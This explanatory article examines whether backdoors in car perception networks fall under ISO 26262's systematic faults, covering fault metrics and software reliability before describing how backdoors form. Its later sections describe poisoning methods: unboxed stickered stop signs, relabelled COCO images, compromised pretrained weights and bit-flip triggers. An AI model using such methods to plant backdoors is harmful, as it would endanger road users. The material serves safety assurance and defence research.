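# Do backdoors in automotive perception networks count as systematic faults under ISO 26262?

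## Car safety faults, perception networks and backdoors

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It covers two classes of fault, random hardware faults and systematic faults. Random hardware faults, such as a memory cell wearing out, have a failure rate that the manufacturer must keep below a limit. Systematic faults, such as programming mistakes, have no failure rate, and to guard against them the manufacturer follows rules for specifying, designing, reviewing and testing the product. A backdoor is a behaviour that a neural network learns from bad training data and that stays hidden until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Cars now rely on neural networks to find signs, lanes and pedestrians in camera images. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that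 ISO did not design the standard with machine learning in mind, so whether a backdoor in such a network counts as a systematic fault is a matter of interpretation.

How a backdoor is classified determines what evidence a manufacturer has to produce. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, says that chipmakers manage systematic failures through rigorous development processes and hold random hardware failures to quantitative metrics, which exclude systematic failures. If a backdoor is a systematic fault, the safety file for a perception network needs records of specification, review and testing, but no estimate of how often the backdoor will act. If it is a random hardware fault, that estimate is required. If it is neither, a manufacturer could meet the requirements of ISO 26262 without making an argument about backdoors, and the evidence would have to be produced under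 another standard.

### What ISO 26262 covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011, for passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, published in December 2018, also covers trucks, buses and motorcycles, but not mopeds, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the volume that defines the standard's vocabulary. ISO is preparing a third edition. On 14 October 2026, a twelve-week ballot opened on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as change management and confidence in software tools. Until ISO publishes the new edition, manufacturers work to the 2018 text.

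Functional safety is narrower than safety in general. ISO 26262 defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of electrical or electronic systems, and the related standard ISO 21448 repeats this definition (ISO, 2022). An airbag firing without a crash is one such hazard. ISO 26262 does not cover fire, electric shock or toxic fumes unless a malfunction directly causes them. It also does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it.

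*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that, in practice, this scope leads engineers to assume that the functional specification is safe and look for deviations from it. If the specification contains no requirement about bad road surfaces, they do not assess the car's behaviour on such surfaces as a malfunction or design a safety mechanism (a technical function that detects or controls faults) to deal with potholes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when a system has no ISO 26262 faults, and its main example is systems that sense their surroundings.

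Carmakers, their suppliers and chipmakers all work to ISO 26262, and independent assessors check the result. Because one firm seldom develops a whole system, customer and supplier sign a Development Interface Agreement, which sets out who does each activity and who provides each piece of evidence. Most of the work happens before production starts. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that, in practice, the industry presumes a vehicle is safe once the maker releases it into series production. A safety defect found later indicates a defective development or manufacturing process, and may lead to a recall.

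### From fault to failure

ISO 26262 gives "fault", "error" and "failure" precise meanings. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause part of a vehicle to fail. An error is a difference between a value or condition in the system and the correct one. A failure occurs when an intended behaviour stops, temporarily or permanently, because a fault has taken effect.

Suppose a programmer writing the software for a braking controller treats a speed in miles per hour as kilometres per hour. The wrong line of code is the fault, and every car with that software has it from the day it leaves the factory. When a car travels at 80 km/h, the controller computes 50 km/h, and this wrong value is the error. The controller then brakes too late, which is the failure. While the car is parked, the fault is still present but produces neither an error nor a failure.

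The chain repeats from one level of the vehicle to the next. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), a volume of guidance, treats a component's failure as a fault in the "item", the complete system or combination of systems under analysis. The late command from the braking controller is a failure of that controller and a fault in the car's braking function. ISO starts the chain from three kinds of cause (software issues, random hardware issues and systematic hardware issues) and notes that faults from different causes can lead to the same vehicle-level failure. For example, a damaged memory cell could also turn 80 into 50, and the two cases would look the same to the driver.

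They call for different remedies, which is why the two classes exist:

- A systematic fault is one whose failure appears in a deterministic way and which only process or design measures can prevent. The wrong unit in the braking software is an example, since the same inputs bring out the same wrong speed in every car with that code.
- A random hardware fault arises unpredictably during the life of a hardware element and follows a probability distribution. The damaged memory cell is an example: nobody can say which car it will strike, but engineers can estimate how many cars in a large fleet it will strike each year.

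### Integrity levels

The effort ISO 26262 requires of a manufacturer depends on the hazard. The standard sets four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). To assign a level to a hazard such as unintended airbag deployment, engineers rate its severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability is how well the driver or other people could still avoid the harm, and C3 is the worst rating.

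*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for reading the official table, which is to add the three digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that the hazard gets no ASIL, and ordinary quality management is enough. An airbag that fires at speed can kill, cars are often at speed, and the driver can do little about it, so the total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) also lists inadvertent airbag deployment as an ASIL D hazard, and puts the outage of a front or rear camera at ASIL B.

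The engineers derive a safety goal from the hazard, and the goal inherits the hazard's ASIL. Here the goal is that the airbag deploys only in a crash that requires it. The engineers then work out how to meet this goal. ISO's example design has two independent accelerometers, mounted along different axes, and two independent firing circuits. The charge ignites only if both circuits close.

The ASIL sets numerical limits on random failures and prescribes the extent of the processes and methods that engineers must use against systematic faults. *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2025), a German text on the design of automated driving, describes both functions. ISO treats the second function as the main one.

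The ratings determine the ASIL mechanically, but assigning the ratings takes judgement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 hazard assessments from industrial projects, all about one malfunction, unintended drive force or torque. The results range from no ASIL to ASIL C, depending on the manoeuvre, the road, the speeds and the people nearby. Two functional safety engineers independently reviewed every case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

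### How a perception network learns

A perception network detects objects, lanes or signs in data from cameras, lidar or radar. For a camera, the input is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, multiplying them by other numbers, called weights, and adding up the results. A network can have many millions of weights. The output is a list of boxes, each with a position in the image, a class such as "stop sign" and a confidence score.

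A training program, not an engineer, sets the network's weights. People first draw a box around each object in the training images and label its class, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes. The program then runs the network on a batch of images and computes the loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between the network's boxes and the human ones. For every weight, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch. After many thousands of these steps, the network's boxes agree closely with the labels. Engineers then measure the network's performance on test images kept out of training.

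Training a perception network produces a file of numbers. The file contains no rule saying that a stop sign is a red octagon with four white letters, and a reviewer cannot check it line by line like a program. Salay and colleagues call this non-transparency and regard it as an obstacle to safety assurance, because an assessor cannot easily be confident that the network works as intended. They add that retraining on the same data can produce a different network, so engineers cannot simply carry over an earlier safety assessment.

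The training set also serves as a specification. In ordinary software, such as a braking controller, engineers write a specification and test the code against it. A specification for recognising a pedestrian is much harder to write, and Salay and colleagues observe that developers use the training set instead, although it is necessarily incomplete. The National Academies likewise conclude that data specify the correct functioning of a machine-learning component, and that this specification always has gaps because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

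A network learns whatever patterns its training examples contain, including ones its developers never noticed. The National Academies cite a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Labeling errors can also damage a network's performance. If annotators leave out a box, place it badly or give it the wrong class, the training program treats their mistake as the right answer.

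### Where the data and the weights come from

A single company seldom produces everything that goes into a perception network. Carmakers and developers of automated driving record video from test vehicles and, in some cases, from customers' cars. Labelling contractors, often in other countries, employ people to draw boxes around objects in the video, and software increasingly proposes boxes for them to correct. Developers add public datasets, released by universities and companies for research, to cover places and weather that their own recordings lack. Many carmakers skip these steps and buy a finished camera system from a supplier that includes the trained network.

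Training a perception network from scratch is expensive, so developers commonly start with pretrained weights, which someone else has fitted to a large, general collection of images, and continue training them on road scenes. The early layers, which respond to edges, colours and textures, need little change.

The carmaker has a Development Interface Agreement with its camera supplier and can ask for evidence under it. It has no such agreement with the university that published a dataset years ago, or with the unknown people whose uploaded photographs were used to train a set of pretrained weights. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists three routes by which a backdoor can enter a network: poisoned training data, compromised pretrained networks, and maliciously altered files of trained weights. Each can begin at a company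 or institution with which the carmaker has no contract.

### The stop-sign detector

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that makes a network give a specific wrong output when a trigger is present in the input, but leaves its performance almost unchanged otherwise. The trigger can be a pattern, an object or an arrangement of things.

This discussion uses one example, a car with a front camera and a network that detects stop signs. The network detects ordinary stop signs as reliably as any competing product, in sun, in rain and at night. When a stop sign carries one particular small sticker, the network does not detect it. Other stickers, graffiti and dirt have no such effect. The engineers' test images contain thousands of stop signs but none with that sticker, so the network passes its tests with a good score.

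Researchers have built networks that behave much like this. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks on object detectors in which a sticker or patch makes the network overlook an object. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) considers a driving network that assigns every pixel of the camera image to a class such as road or car. An attacker can print the trigger on paper or a sticker, and the network behaves normally until the trigger enters the camera's view. The trigger can also be an everyday object. *DETOUR* (2026) used an ordinary mug, photographed from several sides so that the network would learn to react to it at different angles, sizes and positions, and the detector's accuracy on normal images did not fall. The stop-sign example is somewhat simplified. Physical triggers work under many conditions, but Abbasi and colleagues report that they depend on placement, viewpoint and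 image quality, so a real sticker might hide the sign in most frames of the video but not all.

In one version of the example, an attacker adds altered pictures to the training data, in which stop signs carry the sticker but have no boxes around them. In the other version, nobody intends any harm. A road authority puts the sticker on signs awaiting removal, and a labelling contractor tells its staff to leave those signs unboxed because they are no longer in use. In both versions, the network learns not to treat a stop sign with this sticker as a stop sign. The second version is an accidental backdoor, and if the same sticker later appears on a sign at a busy junction, the car misses that sign just as it would after an attack.

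The ASIL of a missed sign depends on who is driving. Suppose the engineers rate a collision at a junction S3 and the approach to junctions E4. If an attentive driver would almost always see the sign and brake, the engineers might choose C1, for a total of 8 and ASIL B. From automation level 3 upward, the car does the driving and the person inside may not be watching the road. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that controllability will generally rise to C3 at these levels, which brings the total to 10 and makes the same missed sign an ASIL D hazard.

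## How ISO 26262 treats random and systematic faults

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults and prescribes methods against systematic faults. Both the targets and the methods depend on the ASIL. The standard's definitions determine which treatment applies to a given fault.

### The definitions in the 2018 edition

The vocabulary volume by ISO (2018) defines the two classes of fault and the failures they lead to. Nobody can predict an individual random hardware failure, but ISO notes that engineers can predict their rates with reasonable accuracy. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or another relevant factor can eliminate it.

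The definition of systematic failure is older than ISO 26262. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has almost the same wording and traces it to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. ISO adapted that general functional safety standard for road vehicles as ISO 26262.

A workshop can replace a worn-out memory chip in the braking controller with a new one of the same type. Replacing the whole controller would not correct the wrong unit of speed, because the new controller would run the same code.

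"Deterministic" here means that the same cause under the same conditions leads to the same failure, however rarely those conditions occur. ISO notes that some systematic faults, such as timing irregularities, can lead to intermittent faults, which appear, disappear and reappear. Suppose two programs in the braking controller share a stored speed value, and one sometimes reads it while the other is halfway through writing it. This happens only when a signal arrives within a window of a few millionths of a second. The resulting fault looks to a driver like a loose connector, but its cause is in the code of every car of that model.

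Hardware can have systematic faults too. According to the guidance volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), systematic faults come from design or specification issues and include software faults and some hardware faults. In Intel's Pentium processor of 1994, for example, a lookup table in the division circuit lacked several entries, so every chip of that design gave the same slightly wrong answer for certain pairs of numbers. The fault was not caused by wear, and Intel had to replace chips with ones of a corrected design.

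The boundary between random and systematic faults is less clear in practice. A worn memory cell also fails for a physical reason, which a physicist with enough information might trace, but ISO 26262 lets engineers treat such hardware failures as random. In *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, an Analog Devices engineer cannot see why one standard describes communication errors as systematic but failures from leakage current as random. One reason is practical, since engineers call a failure random when they can give it a useful rate without knowing each part's history.

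ISO defines that rate for hardware elements only. The failure rate, written λ, is the probability density of failure divided by the probability of survival:

λ(t) = f(t) / R(t)

Here R(t) is the probability that a part still works after t hours, and f(t) describes how failure times are distributed. The quotient gives the chance that a part that has survived so far will fail in the next short interval. ISO assumes that λ is constant, which gives R(t) = e^(−λt), so a part that has worked for five years is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. This is a fair approximation for electronics after early manufacturing defects have shown up and before the parts start to wear out.

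ISO 26262 defines diagnostic coverage as a percentage of a hardware failure rate, and it defines single-point and residual faults in terms of hardware faults. A programming mistake has no failure rate (λ) under the standard, so it cannot enter any calculation that uses these terms.

### Calculating the risk from random hardware failures

Engineers express λ in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. At 500 FIT, about 0.5% of units fail over 10,000 hours of driving, roughly the working life of a car. The rates come from reliability handbooks, accelerated tests at high temperature and voltage, and parts that customers return. Engineers adjust them for the conditions in the car, since a chip beside the engine ages faster than one under a seat.

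Only some of these failures endanger anyone, so engineers sort the possible faults by their effect on a safety goal:

- A safe fault does not significantly raise the probability of violating the goal. An example is a fault in a circuit that only drives a status light.
- A single-point fault violates the goal directly, in an element that has no safety mechanism at all.
- A residual fault also violates the goal directly. The element has a safety mechanism, but the mechanism does not cover this fault.
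- A latent fault does no harm alone and stays unnoticed, but it leaves the car exposed to a second fault. An example is a dead monitoring circuit that nobody knows is dead.

Diagnostic coverage is the percentage of the failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. If a mechanism covers 60% of the dangerous faults in a sensor, the other 40% are residual faults. In the volume on hardware, ISO (2018) excludes from the calculations any mechanism that controls a fault too late. If a wrong speed value can cause a hazard within a fifth of a second, a check that runs once per second doesn't count toward coverage.

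Three figures summarise the result. The single-point fault metric is the share of the failure rate that does not lead directly to a violation:

Single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ of single-point faults + λ of residual faults) / total λ

The latent fault metric applies the same idea to what is left after removing the single-point and residual faults:

Latent fault metric = 1 − λ of latent faults / (total λ − λ of single-point faults − λ of residual faults)

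Both are ratios, and in both the total covers only safety-related hardware. The third figure, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), is an absolute rate. It gives the average probability per hour, over the life of the car, that random hardware failures violate the safety goal. ISO 26262 sets these targets:

| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | PMHF |
|---|---|---|---|
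| A | none | none | none |
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 100 FIT |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 100 FIT |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10 FIT |

At ASIL B the targets are recommendations, which ISO indicates by putting the letter B in brackets.

Suppose the braking controller has an ASIL D safety goal, its safety-related hardware has a total failure rate of 500 FIT, and any fault in that hardware could make the car brake too late. Its safety mechanisms include error-correcting memory and a second processor core that repeats every calculation. They cover 99% of the failure rate, which leaves 5 FIT of residual faults. The single-point fault metric is 1 − 5/500, or 99%, which just meets the ASIL D target.

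Suppose that 30 of the 495 covered FIT are memory faults that the controller corrects without reporting. These faults are latent, because a second fault in the same place could defeat the correction. The latent fault metric is 1 − 30/495, or about 94%, above the target of 90%.

For the PMHF, the engineers start with the 5 FIT of residual faults and add the rate at which a latent fault and a second fault occur in the same car. If both fault rates are constant, the average rate of such pairs is about half the product of the two rates and the lifetime. Even if any of the faults counted in the 500 FIT could be the second fault, the average over a 10,000-hour lifetime is less than 0.1 FIT. The total is about 5.1 FIT, against a target of 10 FIT.

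The standard sets targets for both ratios and an absolute rate because a design can meet one and miss the other. A small circuit with 8 FIT of dangerous faults and no safety mechanism stays under 10 FIT, but its single-point fault metric is zero. A large computer with 2,000 FIT and 99% coverage meets the ratio target, but its residual faults alone amount to 20 FIT.

The 10 FIT limit applies to the safety goal as a whole, so everything that serves the goal counts toward it. The controller in the example accounts for half of the limit, and the speed sensors and brake actuators must together stay within the other half. When several companies develop the system, ISO 26262 lets them divide the target. Instead of using the PMHF, they may examine each hardware fault separately and show that its contribution is small enough.

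A design that meets the target can still violate its safety goal. If a million cars each drive for 10,000 hours, a rate of 10 FIT corresponds to about 100 violations across the fleet. The underlying rates are also estimates, and those for the same part can differ considerably between handbooks. The target values are most useful for comparing a new design with earlier designs that engineers already trust.

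### Methods against systematic faults

The volume on hardware contains two clauses of quantitative evaluation, and ISO states that this is in contrast to software development. Software engineers work through a series of steps known as the V-model. Specification and design run down the left side of the V, and integration and testing run up the right, so that each design step has a matching check. In the volume on management, ISO (2018) applies the model at three levels: the whole system, the hardware and the software. For software, ISO lists these steps:

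1. Specify the software safety requirements.
2. Design the architecture, meaning the division into components and the connections between them.
3. Design and write the individual units, the smallest pieces that engineers can test alone.
4. Verify the units.
5. Integrate them and verify the combination.
6. Test the finished software in its intended environment.

The braking controller with the wrong unit of speed shows how this is meant to work. The architect records that the sensor sends miles per hour. A reviewer compares the code with that record and may notice that the programmer assumed kilometres per hour. If the reviewer misses it, a unit test can feed in 50 and check that the software computes 80. If the tester made the same assumption and expects 50, the test passes, and the mistake remains until somebody connects the real sensor.

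Testers also measure how much of the program their tests have run. Branch coverage, for example, is the percentage of the program's branches that the tests have run. Every "if" creates two branches. Full branch coverage means that every statement has run at least once, but not that it has run with every value. A test with the car at a standstill runs the faulty speed conversion and still passes, because zero miles per hour is also zero kilometres per hour.

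The ASIL determines which methods the engineers should use at each step. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 software methods in the 2011 edition, from coding guidelines to types of integration test. Tables in the standard give each method a mark for each ASIL. Two plus signs mean highly recommended, one means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against. The table on handling errors in the software architecture is a short example:

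| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery, such as repeating a calculation | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation, which keeps the most important functions running | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy, such as different software in each of two channels | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

The marks leave engineers some choice. The four methods in this table are alternatives, so engineers choose a suitable combination and explain why it meets the requirement. Other tables list methods that all apply together, but ISO lets a company replace one with a method outside the table if it gives a rationale. Ward (2024), head of functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, reports in *Developments in ISO 26262* that some users treat the standard as a checklist, although it specifies what they must do and not necessarily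 how.

People outside the development work then check the result through what ISO calls confirmation measures. A confirmation review examines whether a document, such as the safety plan, gives convincing evidence. A functional safety audit examines whether the company followed its processes, and a functional safety assessment judges whether the product achieves functional safety. The trade site 42how summarises three levels of independence for the people who do this:

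- I1 calls for a different person from the one who did the work.
- I2 calls for someone from a different team, with a different direct supervisor.
- I3 calls for someone from a different department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product.

At ASIL D, the functional safety assessment needs the I3 level.

None of this produces a number comparable to 5 FIT. Salay and Czarnecki describe the underlying principle as the idea that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level. They observe that this approach does not focus on measuring error rates. ISO 26262 gives no figure for how many faults remain in software after a company has applied every method for ASIL D, and an assessor cannot calculate one from the company's records.

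### Controlling the faults that remain

ISO 26262 defines a safety measure as an activity or technical solution "to avoid or control systematic failures" and to detect or control random hardware failures. Engineers avoid a systematic failure by keeping the fault out of the product or removing it before release. They control one by limiting the effects of a fault that may still be there. Engineers often say that safety mechanisms deal with random faults and process deals with systematic ones, but this overstates what the standard expects of process.

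Salay and Czarnecki categorize the methods in ISO 26262's software volume. Sorted by purpose, their categories give 32 methods that help prevent faults, such as coding rules and design notations, 41 that help find faults through verification and testing, and 10 that detect or handle errors while the car is running. Ward also lists among the standard's key principles that a design must withstand failures that can still occur at runtime.

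In the braking controller, a range check could reject any speed below zero or above 300 km/h. It would not catch the wrong unit, because 50 km/h is an ordinary speed. A plausibility check could compare the controller's result with a speed derived from satellite positioning. If one is 50 km/h and the other 80 km/h, the controller can warn the driver or switch to a cautious mode. This check can work even if nobody knew about the programming mistake in advance.

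Adding a second copy of the controller would not help, since both copies would compute 50 and agree. The safety consultancy exida states more generally, in its glossary entry *Systematic failure*, that simple redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures. A second source helps only if it differs from the first in a way that matters for the fault.

The same plausibility check can count towards the hardware metrics for one fault and not for another. If a damaged memory cell turns 80 into 50 and the check notices in time, the engineers can claim diagnostic coverage for it. If a programming mistake causes the same error, the check protects the driver equally well but adds nothing to the metrics, because diagnostic coverage is a percentage of a failure rate and a programming mistake has no failure rate. The engineers can then only argue in words that the check is good enough, supported by tests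 in which they inject wrong values.

### Why software has no failure rate

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), defined in probabilistic terms. For functions in continuous use, the highest level, SIL 4, corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. ISO gives this probabilistic definition as the main reason for using a different term in cars, automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which is mainly about systematic faults. IEC 61508 also states that systematic integrity often needs qualitative judgement.

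The traditional reason for using procedures to control systematic failures is that these failures have no probability to estimate. exida says they are not mathematically predictable, and that this is why the safety lifecycle has so many procedures. Research on software reliability in the early 1990s gave a different reason, which is that even if software failures have a rate, nobody can test for long enough to show that it is very low.

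*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument for aircraft software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one test system running continuously would take more than a million years on average to reach its first failure, and 10,000 systems running together would take over a century.

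The calculation for a car is similar. If software fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it survives T hours of testing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, engineers need enough failure-free hours for this probability to fall to 5%:

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of 10 FIT, T is about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years. A thousand test cars would have to drive day and night for 34 years without a failure. If a failure occurred and the engineers corrected the software, they could count the earlier hours only with a strong argument that the correction introduced no new faults.

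Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by examining how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. If the observer starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate, a test of t hours without failure gives only about an even chance that the software will survive another t hours. A year without failure therefore supports modest confidence in one more year, but far too little for a claim about 10,000 years. Stronger claims need evidence from outside the test, such as the simplicity of the design or experience with similar products, and that evidence is hard to quantify.

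Both papers examine ways around the problem. Reliability growth models track the time between failures as programmers remove faults, and project the trend forward. They work for moderate reliability, but a projection to very low failure rates extends far beyond the data. Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, three versions that each failed once in 1,000 hours could be far more reliable together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs. Several versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring how strongly such failures coincide would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

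These arguments limit what testing can prove, but they do not show that a failure rate for software is meaningless. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that view in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), arguing that "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, not when failures occur in use. A program that fails on one exact set of inputs will fail on it every time, but nobody knows in advance when those inputs will arrive. The failures therefore form a random process in time, which engineers can describe with probabilities.

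The timing fault in the braking controller is fully deterministic, but it still has a rate. If the fault can act only during a window of two millionths of a second each time the driver brakes, and the signal that triggers it arrives at random moments, once per second on average, then the chance of triggering it is about two in a million per braking. At 100 brakings an hour, the fault is triggered about 0.0002 times per hour, or 200,000 FIT.

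The engineers could do this calculation only because they already knew about the fault, and they would correct a known fault. A safety argument needs a rate for the faults that nobody has found, and the engineers could estimate that rate only by testing for an impossibly long time. This is the better defence of ISO's approach, and it does not depend on treating "deterministic" and "probabilistic" as opposites.

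The rate of failures from a systematic fault also depends on how people use the product. After the Pentium fault became public, Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong division once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip, made different assumptions about the numbers users divide and estimated once every 24 days. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 400,000 for the same missing table entries. Random hardware failure rates also vary with conditions such as temperature, but engineers know roughly how, and the range is far smaller.

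Standards leave some room for estimates of this kind. IEC 61508 includes an informative annex on a probabilistic approach to software that has already been in use, and ISO 26262 defines its "proven in use" argument by the probability of failure that field data support. Large fleets make such data easier to collect than in 1993, but only after the manufacturer has sold the cars. A million cars driven for 300 hours a year accumulate 300 million hours in the first year, while a thousand test cars driven around the clock would need 34 years.

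## How backdoors form in perception networks and what tests have shown

A perception network acquires a backdoor through ordinary training. Training treats every label as correct, so if some examples combine a trigger with a wrong label, the network minimizes its loss by learning both the normal task and the trigger. Researchers have produced such networks since 2017, first for cameras and later for lidar. Most tests used image datasets, and a few used photographs or recordings of real objects.

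### The training objective

Researchers describe the process by splitting the loss into two terms:

loss(w) = Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x′), y′)

The first sum runs over the clean examples, where x is an image and y its correct label. The second runs over the poisoned examples, where x′ is an image containing the trigger and y′ is the wrong label paired with it. In the stop-sign example, y′ is a label file with no box for the sign. Here f is the network with weights w, and L measures the mismatch between its output and the label. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for lidar data, and *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for camera images.

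The training program adds up one loss over a single set of files, without splitting it into these two sums. If an attacker altered the data, only the attacker knows which examples belong to the second sum, and if someone mislabelled the examples by mistake, nobody knows.

A common choice for L is the negative logarithm of the confidence the network gives to the labelled answer. Suppose the training set for the stop-sign detector has 10,000 pictures of stop signs, and annotators left the box off 200 of them. If those 200 signs look like the others, nothing in the image shows which ones the annotators skipped. Unless it memorises individual pictures, the network achieves the lowest loss by reporting every stop sign with 98% confidence, the share of signs that have boxes. The total loss is then about 980, and four-fifths of it comes from the 200 signs without boxes.

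If all 200 signs carry the same sticker, the network can reach a much lower loss, close to zero, by reporting ordinary signs with almost 100% confidence and stickered signs with almost 0%. Training therefore tends towards this solution. Random labelling errors make a detector slightly less confident about all stop signs, which engineers can see in their tests, but errors that always occur with one visible feature create a rule about that feature and leave confidence on ordinary signs intact.

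### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Abbasi and colleagues define the two standard measures as probabilities. Clean accuracy is the probability that the network gives the right answer on a test image without the trigger. The attack success rate is the probability that it gives the attacker's intended answer on a test image with the trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that someone has altered or mislabelled.

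If the stop-sign detector finds 960 of 1,000 ordinary signs and misses 190 of 200 signs with the sticker, its clean accuracy is 96% and its attack success rate is 95%. A detector without a backdoor might also miss 8 of the 200, because some signs are far away or half hidden. The backdoor's effect is then the other 182 misses. This comparison matters most for attacks that make objects disappear, since every detector misses some objects.

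Testers measure clean accuracy and attack success rate on separate sets of images, so high clean accuracy gives no information about the attack success rate. A normal test set is enough for clean accuracy, but measuring the attack success rate requires images that contain the trigger, so the tester must know or guess what the trigger is.

For object detectors, researchers usually report mean average precision (mAP) instead of clean accuracy. This score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects, reports objects that are not there or places its boxes badly.

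### BadNets and the first stop-sign test

Research on backdoors in image networks goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. The customer specifies the number and size of the layers, keeps some images back as a private test, and accepts the network if it reaches an agreed accuracy on them. A dishonest trainer can meet this condition and still add a backdoor, because the customer's images do not contain the trigger.

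Gu and colleagues showed that the weights of a single network, in the architecture the customer ordered, can both perform the normal task and detect a backdoor's trigger. The easiest design would use a separate network for each job and a final stage that chooses between their outputs, but the customer would notice the extra parts. The researchers first tested the single-network backdoor on handwritten digits, where a small mark in the corner of the image changed the network's answer.

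Researchers trained a backdoored network on American traffic signs. When a stop sign carried a trigger such as a yellow Post-it note, the network classified it as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on signs without the trigger fell by less than 1%.

Other researchers had already made stickers that fool a normally trained network. Those attacks require a sticker pattern calculated to exploit weaknesses the network happens to have. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger first and training teaches the network to respond to it, so the trigger can look like anything, including something nobody would notice on a street sign.

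Gu and colleagues also retrained the backdoored American network to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network performed about 25% worse, on average, when the trigger was in the picture. This effect was weaker than the original because the trigger made the network less accurate in general and did not produce one chosen answer. Even so, a user who retrained the network for a different country would inherit part of the original trainer's backdoor.

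### How a carmaker can inherit a backdoor

Experiments since *BadNets* assume that attackers have different degrees of access, which correspond to different points in a carmaker's supply chain. A contributor to a public dataset can change only some of the data, a labelling contractor can change only the labels, and a supplier of trained weights controls the whole training process.

Chaturvedi and colleagues assume an attacker in the weakest position, who can alter part of a public lidar dataset but has no access to the victim's training program or network design. The attacker changes existing recordings and their labels, then releases the dataset or gets it into a public benchmark. Any company that later trains on it can pick up the backdoor, even if the attacker has never heard of that company.

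An attacker who tampers with the labels does not need to change the images. Zhao and colleagues used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger. They found 1,779 suitable pictures (1.5%) among the 118,287 training images in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. In one version of the experiment they deleted the box around the person, and in another they changed the person's label to "stop sign". A customer who inspected the photographs for stickers or signs of editing would find nothing, because every photograph was genuine.

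A supplier of pretrained weights has the most freedom. *DETOUR* assumes the attacker is a model provider who controls the architecture, the weights and the whole training process, then publishes the model for download. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the attacker can influence training itself, citing the common practice of renting outside computing services or starting from somebody else's weights.

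A backdoor can survive fine-tuning, the further training on a developer's own road scenes. If the new images do not contain the trigger, the loss is the same whether or not the network would react to it, so training does not directly remove the reaction. The backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, retrained a backdoored lane detector for 50 passes over clean data, and the attack success rate fell from 74% to 64%. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned traffic-sign detectors with 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the trigger still caused the detectors to miss more than 40% of the signs. A carmaker would use far more than 100 images, so this result is weak evidence about industrial practice.

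Attackers can also alter the weights after training. Abbasi and colleagues describe work from 2023 on normal-looking networks in which flipping a single bit in memory activates a backdoor. An attacker can flip that bit by reading neighbouring memory cells very rapidly. A random hardware fault could also flip it, but this is very unlikely because a network is stored in hundreds of millions of bits.

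### Accidental backdoors

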